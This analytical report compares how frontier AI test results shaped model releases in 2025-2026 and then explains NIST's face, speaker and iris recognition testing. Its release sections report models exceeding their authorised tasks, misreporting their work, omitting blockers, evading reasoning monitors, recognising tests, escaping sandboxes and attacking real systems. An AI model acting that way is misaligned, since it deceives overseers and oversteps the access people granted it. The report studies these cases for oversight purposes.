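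Khan's main objection is that this is "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" rather than a real gate. Bad publicity might discourage a reckless release, and a developer might later be liable for the harm. She thinks this combination is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because holding a developer liable afterwards doesn't undo them.

The deadline makes the problem worse because the requirement would be weakest when testers had the most models to evaluate. Suppose CAISI can test one model at a time, each test takes four weeks, and companies can legally release after six weeks even if testing isn't finished. If three companies submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish the first in week four, the second in week eight, and the third in week 12. The second and third companies could therefore release at week six without a completed evaluation.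 Releases bunch together when companies compete, so this could happen often.

There is still a good case for the design. Khan accepts that it prevents a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release a model, and she considers this a legitimate aim. A government could also misuse a power to block releases. CAISI's tests had little influence on the administration's decisions about Anthropic's models in 2026, and a formal veto might not give the results more influence. The deadline protects developers from an official who delays a model without giving a reason, and OpenAI's plan would let other testers examine the model before or alongside CAISI.

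The duty to publish would be valuable in itself, because CAISI has stopped publishing its own reports on American models. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would have to disclose what the centre found, whether or not the White House wanted it public. The proposal would leave every track at "informs" on this reference's scale, but the findings would reach many more people.

Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, or matching the centre's funding to its workload. An extension would fix the worst fault without giving the government a veto. It should be short, available only once, and require CAISI to publish a reason. The centre could also use early results to decide which models to finish testing first, so that a routine update doesn't delay testing of a model that has just completed a difficult cyber range.

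Anthropic proposed a stricter plan eight days after OpenAI. Its plan is modelled on the American aviation regulator and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would reach the "stops" step, but it requires much better tests. If officials can ban a product because of its score, they need to know that it would get the same result on another set of tasks, and the current results for propensity and self-improvement don't show that. Cyber is the best candidate for a first legal threshold because the institutes have the longest series of comparable results there.

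OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those rules quickly, whereas building the tests and hiring the testers would take years. The duties California imposes could then disappear before anything replaced them. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations on time.

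More recently, OpenAI has called on leading developers to agree on shared limits, under which each would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold of general ability. The company suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests as a rough measure of that ability. At the initial threshold, developers would first have to show that they could monitor their models well enough. Such a rule wouldn't belong to any single track, which is an advantage if a new danger appears where nobody is testing. But skill at predicting text is weak evidence of whether a model can build a weapon or would attack a stranger's server, so developers would still need the separate tracks to decide which safeguards were adequate.

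## What happened to releases when results came in

Under OpenAI's written rules, the heaviest consequence, a halt to development, applies only to a Critical result in cyber, biology or AI research. Yet by the end of November 2026 the company had given customers at least four models it rated Critical in cyber. The Astra model it cancelled had overstepped its instructions and misreported its own work, faults that count for much less under the same rules.

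The table lists ten decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic or the US government, with the heaviest step each one reached on the four-step scale.

| Release | Track and tester | Result | What changed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology; OpenAI | Treated as High | Released with extra safeguards | Requires safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber; Anthropic and UK AISI | First model to complete The Last Ones | Only selected defenders got it | Restricts access |
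| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Cyber; Anthropic and CAISI | Strong hacking ability | US export controls took them offline for a time | Stops |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Probably cyber; tester unclear | Unclear | The US government delayed it, then approved it | Stops |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber; OpenAI | Critical | Staged release; fullest hacking help only for vetted users | Restricts access |
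| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Biology; Anthropic | CB-1 | Safeguards on Fable, vetting for Mythos | Restricts access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Biology; Anthropic | CB-1 | Released with expanded safeguards | Requires safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Propensity; OpenAI | Exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Cancelled | Stops |
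| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Cyber; OpenAI and Irregular | Critical | Stricter default limits; extra review for wider access | Restricts access |
| Unnamed Anthropic models, November 2026 | Safeguards; Anthropic | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | General release paused | Stops |

### Cyber: restricting part of a model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend important software and infrastructure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of the company.

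The hold ended when Anthropic found a way to sell the model without its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to everyone, but a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers in its place when a conversation turns to topics such as hacking. Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing members, lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block too much, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

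OpenAI has since done something similar. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, and it planned to give ChatGPT subscribers access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In November OpenAI released a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers.

GPT-6.2 Astra was again better at hacking. On recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, it achieved arbitrary code execution in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). When the security company Irregular tested it, it also found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model got through a fully protected target. OpenAI still released the model to subscribers on the first day, but with tighter default limits, which it admitted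 made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

Anthropic had loosened its limits a week earlier. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, so the classifiers may have got better at recognising harmless requests. Either way, "requires safeguards" covers a wide range of strictness, so two companies on the same step can treat the same customer quite differently.

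### Biology: safeguards, and some vetting

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution and released it with more safeguards. Anthropic took the same approach in September 2026. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (the CB-1 level) but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports some uncertainty about this judgment. The company kept the biological safeguards it already had on Fable 5, so the result changed nothing for customers.

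But Anthropic's response to biological risk also restricts access. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that a laboratory that wants the stronger model's help has to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Working biologists therefore face much the same arrangement as hackers and defenders. But a cyber result once kept an entire model from the public for months, and no biological result in the table has done that.

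### The cancelled Astra and its successor

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks and had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

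For customers, the cancellation meant a short delay. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6 and retrain it, rewarding the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the cancelled model's planned October release.

GPT-6.2 Astra still showed some of the poor reporting that was one of Jain's two complaints about its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests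 was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra contain no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much better its released successor was, or what standard OpenAI sets for release.

Developers released two other models despite worrying behaviour. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra knowing that UK AISI had seen the model make unauthorised attacks in simulations. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done in cyber evaluations. Developers stopped one of the four releases with a known behavioural problem.

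Developers seem more often to deal with such problems in the next model's training. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 tasks, most of them impossible to solve without escaping it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which could explain some of the drop.

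Results from tests of AI research ability have had little effect on releases. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public release that the company rates High for self-improvement. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. At Anthropic, the dispute is about the rating. The company rated the risk from Mythos 5.1's research abilities as low, and METR's tests supported that rating. When version 5.2 came out, Mowshowitz (2026) accused Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* of "gaslighting" readers about one of its autonomy threat models.

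### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed the work that comes before a release. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both were dealing with models that had attacked real systems.

OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot through a weakness in the system that looks up web addresses. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August covered this run, the company paused it about two hours late.

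OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By 17 November it had resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*), so the pause lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI announced the pause and the cancelled release within days of each other, but they were separate decisions, because the model behind the incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

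Anthropic's November announcements are also easy to confuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed new legislation and described steps the company had already taken. One was to pause the general release of new frontier models until their misuse classifiers improved. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" for more capable models, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

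The six weeks in the headlines refer to Anthropic's separate decision to move the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes this delay from the release pause. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the later start. It gives the company time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to this kind of work. Because the later start is a precaution, it isn't evidence of how much weight any track carries. Only the release pause shows a test result changing a release.

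Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as which kind.

### Practice compared with the written rules

The cases in biology and AI research fit the written rules well. A High rating in biology led to safeguards, as OpenAI's framework requires, and a High rating in AI self-improvement led to internal controls without delaying the release.

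OpenAI has responded to Critical cyber ratings with safeguards and restricted access, a milder response than the phrase "halt further development" suggests. So far, it has judged its safeguards sufficient for every model it has announced as Critical in cyber. For propensity results, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for stronger safeguards at most, but OpenAI cancelled a model.

One likely reason is that classifiers are better suited to stopping misuse. A filter can detect and block a request for a working exploit, but when a model exceeds its authority during a routine coding job, there is no forbidden request to block. Monitoring can catch some of these cases, but further training is more reliable. That training takes time and so delays the release.

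OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, because an agent that misreports its work is a bad product and harms paying customers first. The harm from a pathogen or a cyberattack falls mostly on people who never bought the model. A company might therefore act on some behavioural faults without any rule, but need a rule to make it act on dangerous capabilities.

It is therefore only partly right that cyber results lead to restricted access, biological results to added safeguards and behavioural results to halted releases. The claim about cyber results holds for the companies' own decisions. The claim about biological results leaves out the vetting for Mythos. The claim about behavioural results rests on GPT-6.1 Astra alone, and the clearest other case of a developer halting a release came from the safeguards track, when Anthropic found its classifiers inadequate.

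### Government power and government evidence

The US government made the most forceful interventions, and test results apparently had little influence on them. Within weeks of the June launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. The contest among the president's associates had more influence. According to Transformer, it involved former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Fable was on general release by 1 September, when version 5.1 came out.

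CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decision on GPT-5.6, whose release the administration delayed and then approved. The administration was presumably concerned about cyber risks, since the president's June order on testing covers nothing else. Transformer's account could understate CAISI's role, because a test days before a ban may have alarmed the officials who then fought over it, and private advice is hard for journalists to trace. Even so, the people who could act on CAISI's findings had other interests in the outcome.

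UK AISI influences releases in a different way. OpenAI and Anthropic can use its findings to fix their safeguards before launch, and they credit it in their documentation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has separate sections on AISI's tests of alignment and of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. AISI also has a team that attacks the monitors frontier companies use internally. This work doesn't necessarily change release dates, so AISI may have improved several releases without leaving a public trace. CAISI gets no such credit, but this is limited evidence that it is useless, because a fault it reported in a classified setting, for example, would not appear in a public document.

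No public case shows a British result delaying or stopping a release, though two results might have. The first was GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated supply-chain attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some tests the model continued even after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. AISI's full report appeared 25 days after the release.

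The second was GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and that the median run cost only $168. AISI tested a pre-release version but published its results two weeks after the release. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the public model had stricter safeguards and that wider access required an additional security review.

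The same result affected British cyber defence. AISI showed it to the prime minister before publication. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take old systems offline, disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, and treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This is a good use of a result by a government that can't block a release, but it would have been more useful before 17 November, when ChatGPT subscribers got the model.

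American test results could have more influence if the White House used them to check companies' promises. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but AP reports that his administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

### Motives and unseen decisions

Companies had political and commercial reasons for some of these decisions. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump, and days after admitting that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. A company in that position benefits from looking careful. The test results could still be accurate, but OpenAI might have decided differently under less scrutiny.

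Anthropic announced its November measures 11 days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or will see when pretraining starts. The share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already presented a delay of more than a month to investors as a risk. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence that safety announcements raise share prices.

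There are also too few cases, from only two developers over 17 months, to estimate how often behavioural results stop a release. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, no release would have been stopped over a model's behaviour. If it had held back GPT-6.2 Astra because the model left obstacles out of its reports, half of the four releases would have been stopped.

Other decisions never become public. A developer can retrain a model before anyone outside hears of it, or release it despite a bad result and leave the result out of the documentation. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because the Wall Street Journal reported on it and OpenAI confirmed the story. Without that report, customers might have noticed only that the version numbers skipped from 6 to 6.2.

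## How NIST tests face, speaker and iris recognition

In most cases so far, the company that tested a model also decided whether to release it. NIST, the American standards institute, separates these two jobs when it tests biometric software, which recognises people by their faces, voices or eyes. NIST measures how often the software makes mistakes and publishes the figures. The agency or company that wants to use the software decides how many mistakes to accept.

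For faces and irises, developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on sequestered images, which the developers never see. For voices, NIST sends recordings to the developers, who run their own systems and return the scores.

### Two kinds of mistake

When a border gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport, it performs verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching. The software gives the two images a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can wrongly reject two images of the same person (a false non-match) or wrongly accept images of two different people (a false match).

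A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more genuine travellers. A developer can therefore make either error as rare as it likes by letting the other become more common. For example, a gate that opens for everybody never rejects a genuine traveller. A claim such as "99.5% accurate" therefore means very little by itself. *NIST Symposium* (Grother, Ngan and Watson) lists the questions a buyer should ask anyone who makes such a claim, including how often the software accepts the wrong person at the same threshold.

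NIST fixes one error rate and compares algorithms on the other. In several of its 1:1 face tests, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly accepts only one in a million pairs of images of different people, then reports the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Each algorithm needs its own threshold because developers use different scales for their scores.

Identification, or one-to-many (1:N) matching, means searching a database for a person, as police do with a photo of an unknown suspect. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return a match. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. NIST compares face algorithms by their miss rates when the false positive identification rate is limited to three in a thousand,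 as Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* explains.

Identification needs its own measures because the risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison, and the comparisons are independent. A search of 12 million faces would return about 12 strangers on average. To keep false positives to three searches in a thousand, the chance per comparison would have to be about one in four billion.

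### Face tests, from single rounds to continuous testing

The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) began in 2000 as a one-off comparison. NIST ran every system on the same database, so differences in the results came from the software, not the photos. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* lists further rounds in 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. In 2002 NIST banned manual help, and in 2006 it measured performance on data withheld from developers. The 2013 round took about a year and a half, so a developer who improved an algorithm in the meantime had to wait for the next round.

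By 2017 NIST had switched to continuous testing, in which developers submit an algorithm when it is ready. NIST says this fits developers' schedules better. The tests also grew, and in 2018 the main identification dataset contained 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018). By April 2019 the programme had four tracks: verification, identification, image quality and morph detection (NIST, 2019). A morph blends two people's faces and may let both travel on one passport.

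In 2023 NIST split the programme in two, as Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers who is in an image, including verification, identification and a test on twins. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers what else software can tell about an image, such as the person's age, the quality of the photo, or whether it is a morph. The procedures for taking part stayed the same. In the main tracks, a developer can submit once every four calendar months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page NIST still updates.

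A long series of comparable results makes progress easy to see. At a false match rate of one in a million, software submitted in 2017 by the American company Rank One Computing rejected 28% of genuine pairs. By 2023 the company had cut that to less than 0.2%, according to slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, who advise buyers to update their software regularly to benefit from such gains.

NIST can also use the programme to study questions that no developer asked. In December 2019 it published a study of whether face recognition is equally accurate across demographic groups. It tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. For most of the algorithms, accuracy varied widely between groups.

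Such differences persist. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports that one algorithm, comparing men aged 20 to 35 at one fixed threshold, falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. To get the lower rate for everybody, an owner would have to raise the threshold, and the software would then reject more genuine users from every country.

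False non-match rates also vary, but by less. For a competitive American algorithm, Grother, Ngan and Watson report rates from 0.16% to 0.54% depending on country of birth. One cause is that many cameras underexpose dark skin and lose detail the algorithm needs. Better cameras and lighting can fix some of that without changes to the software.

On 30 October 2026 NIST closed the 1:N face track to submissions and planned to reopen it on 30 November with new datasets. NIST published 1:1 results as usual in October and November. It had also suspended its face and iris tests from early August to 8 September 2025 to upgrade its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*. Both breaks were for technical changes, not because NIST doubted its results.

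### Speaker recognition

NIST ran its first Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE) in 1996, with 10 systems and 4,000 trials. In each trial, a system gets a sample of a known person's voice and a second recording, and must decide whether that person speaks in the second recording. Greenberg (2024), in *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, counts about 20 evaluations since then. Recent ones have typically involved hundreds of systems and millions of trials.

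The SRE still runs in rounds. Each begins with a published plan and ends with a workshop where NIST presents the official results and researchers discuss their methods. NIST's *Speaker Recognition* describes the overall aim as driving the technology forward. More than 70 research sites have taken part.

NIST (2024) published the first version of its plan for the 2024 round, SRE24, on 10 June, more than three months before the test began. The plan gave the rules, the data format and the scoring formula. NIST revised it four times, the last time during the test. Teams worked on the test data from 24 September to 1 November, got their results a week later and met at a workshop in Puerto Rico in December. They had to describe their systems in detail before they could see their results. NIST bars teams that skip the workshop from later rounds.

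SRE24 had audio, visual and audio-visual tracks. It used new phone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. In the compulsory part, all teams trained their audio systems on the same speech data, so a better result should come from a better method. In an optional part, teams could use any data they liked, which showed how much extra data helped.

*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part. Systems that combined sound and pictures did significantly better than those that used only one, and unrestricted training data also improved performance significantly. Surprisingly, some systems recognised a person better from three 10-second samples than from three 60-second ones.

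Since the teams had the recordings, NIST depended partly on their honesty. The rules forbade them to listen to the recordings or to use information from one trial in another. A team might have cheated without being caught, which is much harder when NIST runs the software itself. But letting teams run their own systems allows researchers to enter experimental ones that would be difficult to package for someone else's computers.

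### What each mistake costs

A miss and a false alarm are rarely equally bad, and the person a system is listening for may turn up often or hardly ever. The SRE combines all this in a single number, the detection cost:

C = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target)

P_miss is how often the system misses the right person when they are present, and P_fa is how often it raises a false alarm when they are absent. C_miss and C_fa are the penalties assigned to those two errors, and P_target is the assumed probability that the right person is present.

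NIST then divides the result by the cost of the better of two constant answers, always "no" and always "yes":

normalised cost = C / min(C_miss × P_target, C_fa × (1 − P_target))

A value of 0 means the system is perfect, 1 means it is no better than always giving the same answer, and anything above 1 means it is worse than that.

Take a system with 10% misses and 2% false alarms. Suppose that both mistakes cost 1 and the right person is present in 1% of trials:

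C = 1 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0208

Always answering "no" would cost 0.01, so the normalised cost is 2.08. The system is about twice as bad as having no system. In 10,000 trials, the right person is present in 100. The system catches 90 of those and misses 10, but it also raises 198 false alarms in the other 9,900. It therefore makes 208 mistakes, while always answering "no" would make 100.

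Now suppose that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and the right person is present in 5% of trials:

C = 10 × 0.10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.069

Always answering "no" would cost 0.5, so the normalised cost falls to 0.138. With the same error rates, the system has gone from useless to very useful. The second setting might suit a user who would rather check several false leads than lose a real one.

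SRE24 was closer to the first case. NIST set both costs at 1 and averaged the results for two values of P_target, 0.01 and 0.005. With P_target at 0.01, the normalised cost simplifies to P_miss + 99 × P_fa, so false alarms count heavily. A system that missed 10% of targets would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.9% to beat a system that always answers "no".

For each trial, the systems returned a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording was if the target was speaking than if someone else was. NIST then applied a threshold to turn this into a yes or no. With P_target at 0.01, it required a likelihood ratio of 99, because the odds before hearing the recording were 99 to 1 that the speaker was a stranger. A system whose likelihood ratios were all ten times too high would accept too many strangers, even if it always scored the target above everyone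 else. NIST also calculated the lowest cost each system could have reached with the best threshold, so developers could see roughly how much they lost through badly scaled scores.

In the audio track, NIST also divided the trials into eight groups, by gender, by whether the two recordings came from the same type of source, and by whether they were in the same language. It calculated the cost for each group and averaged the eight, which made it harder for good results in large groups to hide a weakness in a small one. A system that failed whenever the language changed would do worse in half the groups, even if few trials involved a change of language.

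### Iris recognition

The Iris Exchange (IREX) programme has a new purpose for almost every numbered study. NIST's *Iris Exchange (IREX) Overview* describes them:

| Study | Purpose |
|---|---|
| IREX I | How far suppliers can compress iris images, and whether one supplier's software can read another's |
| IREX II | How well software can judge the quality of an image |
| IREX III | Accuracy of database searches; the first independent public test of them |
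| IREX IV | Whether developers do better if they know the cost of each mistake; a standard for compressed images |
| IREX V | Guidance for people who collect iris images |
| IREX VI | Whether an iris stays recognisable over the years |
| IREX VII | A framework for connecting the parts of an iris system; never implemented |
| IREX VIII | Specifications for the identity cards of US federal staff |
| IREX IX | Different wavelengths of light, images taken at an angle, and forensic use |
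| IREX 10 | Continuous test of identification |

Several of these studies serve purposes other than ranking algorithms. The early ones supported technical standards, so that an agency could buy a camera from one company and matching software from another.

*IREX IV* (Quinn, Grother and colleagues, 2013) tested 66 algorithms from 12 companies and universities to find out whether developers could improve their results if they knew in advance how heavily each kind of mistake would be penalized. This might help because, as in the speaker example, a developer who knows that false alarms carry a small penalty can tune the software to catch more people.

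In 2013, NIST's IREX VI study reported on whether iris recognition gets worse as people age. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame published several criticisms of the study, and NIST replied in the same journal. On its *IREX VI homepage*, NIST thanks the journal for publishing both sides. Outsiders could challenge NIST's conclusions because it had published its full analysis, although it generally can't share the operational images it uses. In IREX IX, NIST addressed this limitation by adding secondary tests on public images, which developers could reproduce.

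Any company or university can enter IREX 10 for free and make one submission every four months. NIST does not share the images. The database covers 500,000 people, and most of the accuracy results come from 700,000 searches. NIST's *IREX 10* ranks algorithms by miss rate, with false positives fixed at one search in a hundred, and gives a 90% confidence interval for each result. One table lists only each developer's best submission, and another lists every submission, including the failures.

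Much of the remaining error comes from bad photographs. NIST found that discarding the worst 1% of searches, presumably those where people blinked, moved or looked away, cut misses by almost 20%. A buyer might therefore gain more from a better camera than from a better algorithm. NIST marks processing times measured since September 2025 as provisional, because software ran more slowly after an upgrade and it doesn't yet know why. The track closed for the same month as the face identification track.

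### Who sets the pass mark

Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, says in his slides that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement, and that the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) gives a curve for each algorithm that relates the threshold to the false match rate, so the owner can pick the rate that suits its security needs.

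Two owners can reasonably set very different thresholds for the same algorithm. A detective with a photo of a suspect might set the threshold at zero and look through the eight closest faces, since a wrong candidate wastes only a little time if the detective checks carefully. Nobody checks the results at an unattended gate, so its owner needs a high threshold and has to accept that the gate will turn away some people it should admit.

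The results influence purchases. FedScoop reports that border officials rely on NIST to evaluate the algorithms they use. In Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, the chief revenue officer of Tech5, which sells fingerprint software, says customers use NIST's tests as a reference when they choose large identity systems. A customer could, for instance, set its own pass mark, independently of NIST, and refuse to consider any algorithm that rejects more than 0.5% of genuine travellers.

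NIST tries to stop anyone from treating a good result as its approval. NIST (2019) warned in its report on face identification that naming a product did not mean NIST recommended or endorsed it. The rules for speaker recognition are stricter. Participants can publish their own results but can't advertise their rank or claim to have won, and NIST leaves team names out of its report.

The face leaderboards name developers, and companies advertise their places. In August 2026 IDEMIA (2026), a French supplier, announced that it was first in most of the identification scenarios and that the results "validate our investments". Despite NIST's disclaimer, buyers who don't read the full report probably treat a high rank as an informal endorsement. Anonymous results would prevent that, but agencies couldn't use them to choose a supplier.

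NIST recently set one pass mark of its own. From 30 November 2026, a developer new to the 1:N face track must first submit a 1:1 algorithm that is accurate enough at comparing visa photos with border photos. The algorithm must reject no more than 2.5% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. About seven in ten of the algorithms with a published result meet this standard, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The rule governs only entry to the test, so a company that fails can still sell its software.

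### Tuning to the test

Developers can't train on the sequestered test images, but they get a score for every submission and can keep the changes that raise it. The American company Paravision, for example, was on its 23rd submission to the 1:1 face test by late 2026. The four-month limit slows this tuning to three attempts a year but doesn't prevent it.

Luck can affect the ranking at the top of the table. Suppose a developer submits 23 equally good algorithms that each reject 0.20% of genuine pairs in the long run, and NIST tests each one on a million such pairs. If their errors were independent, the best of the 23 would score almost 0.01 percentage points better than its long-run rate. In the test on police mugshots, that is about the gap between the four leaders, at 0.20%, and the next group, at 0.21%. In practice, successive versions of one product share many of their errors, which reduces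 the effect of luck, while deliberate tuning could add to it. Neither luck nor tuning could plausibly explain Rank One's improvement from 28% to below 0.2%.

Tuning therefore justifies ignoring small differences in rank, but not dismissing the programme. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* makes a similar point about the ten algorithms that were within a hundredth of a point of each other in September. The best defence against tuning is to test on new images, because an algorithm fitted too closely to the old ones should do worse on them. NIST is adding datasets to the 1:N test that will cover more kinds of camera, more variation in image quality and longer gaps between photos.

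### Distance from the field

Even an untuned result may be a poor guide to how software will perform at a particular airport. In late 2026 the best developers' software rejected about 0.15% of genuine pairs when it compared visa photos with border photos, but close to 4% when one of the photos came from a self-service kiosk, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. At those rates, a million genuine travellers would face about 1,500 rejections in the first case and nearly 40,000 in the second. One algorithm rejected only 0.53% at kiosks in the September results, but the later article omits it without explanation. Biometric Update advises buyers to look at the dataset closest to their own conditions and to write contracts for the exact software version that was tested.

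Grother, Ngan and Watson of NIST distinguish three kinds of test and acknowledge what their own method leaves out. NIST's leaderboards come from technology tests, which run algorithms on stored images. These tests are cheap, repeatable and fair, and can include millions of people, but they don't measure how often a camera fails to take a usable photo or what people do with the result. Scenario tests measure how people and cameras interact by putting volunteers in a mock-up of, say, an airport gate. Time and cost limit these tests to hundreds of people, and testers can't repeat them exactly.

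People who use face recognition can make serious mistakes. The same slides include the case of Nijeer Parks, whom American police arrested after a face search returned the wrong person. An algorithm's error rate doesn't show whether an officer will treat a candidate from a search as a lead to check or as proof.

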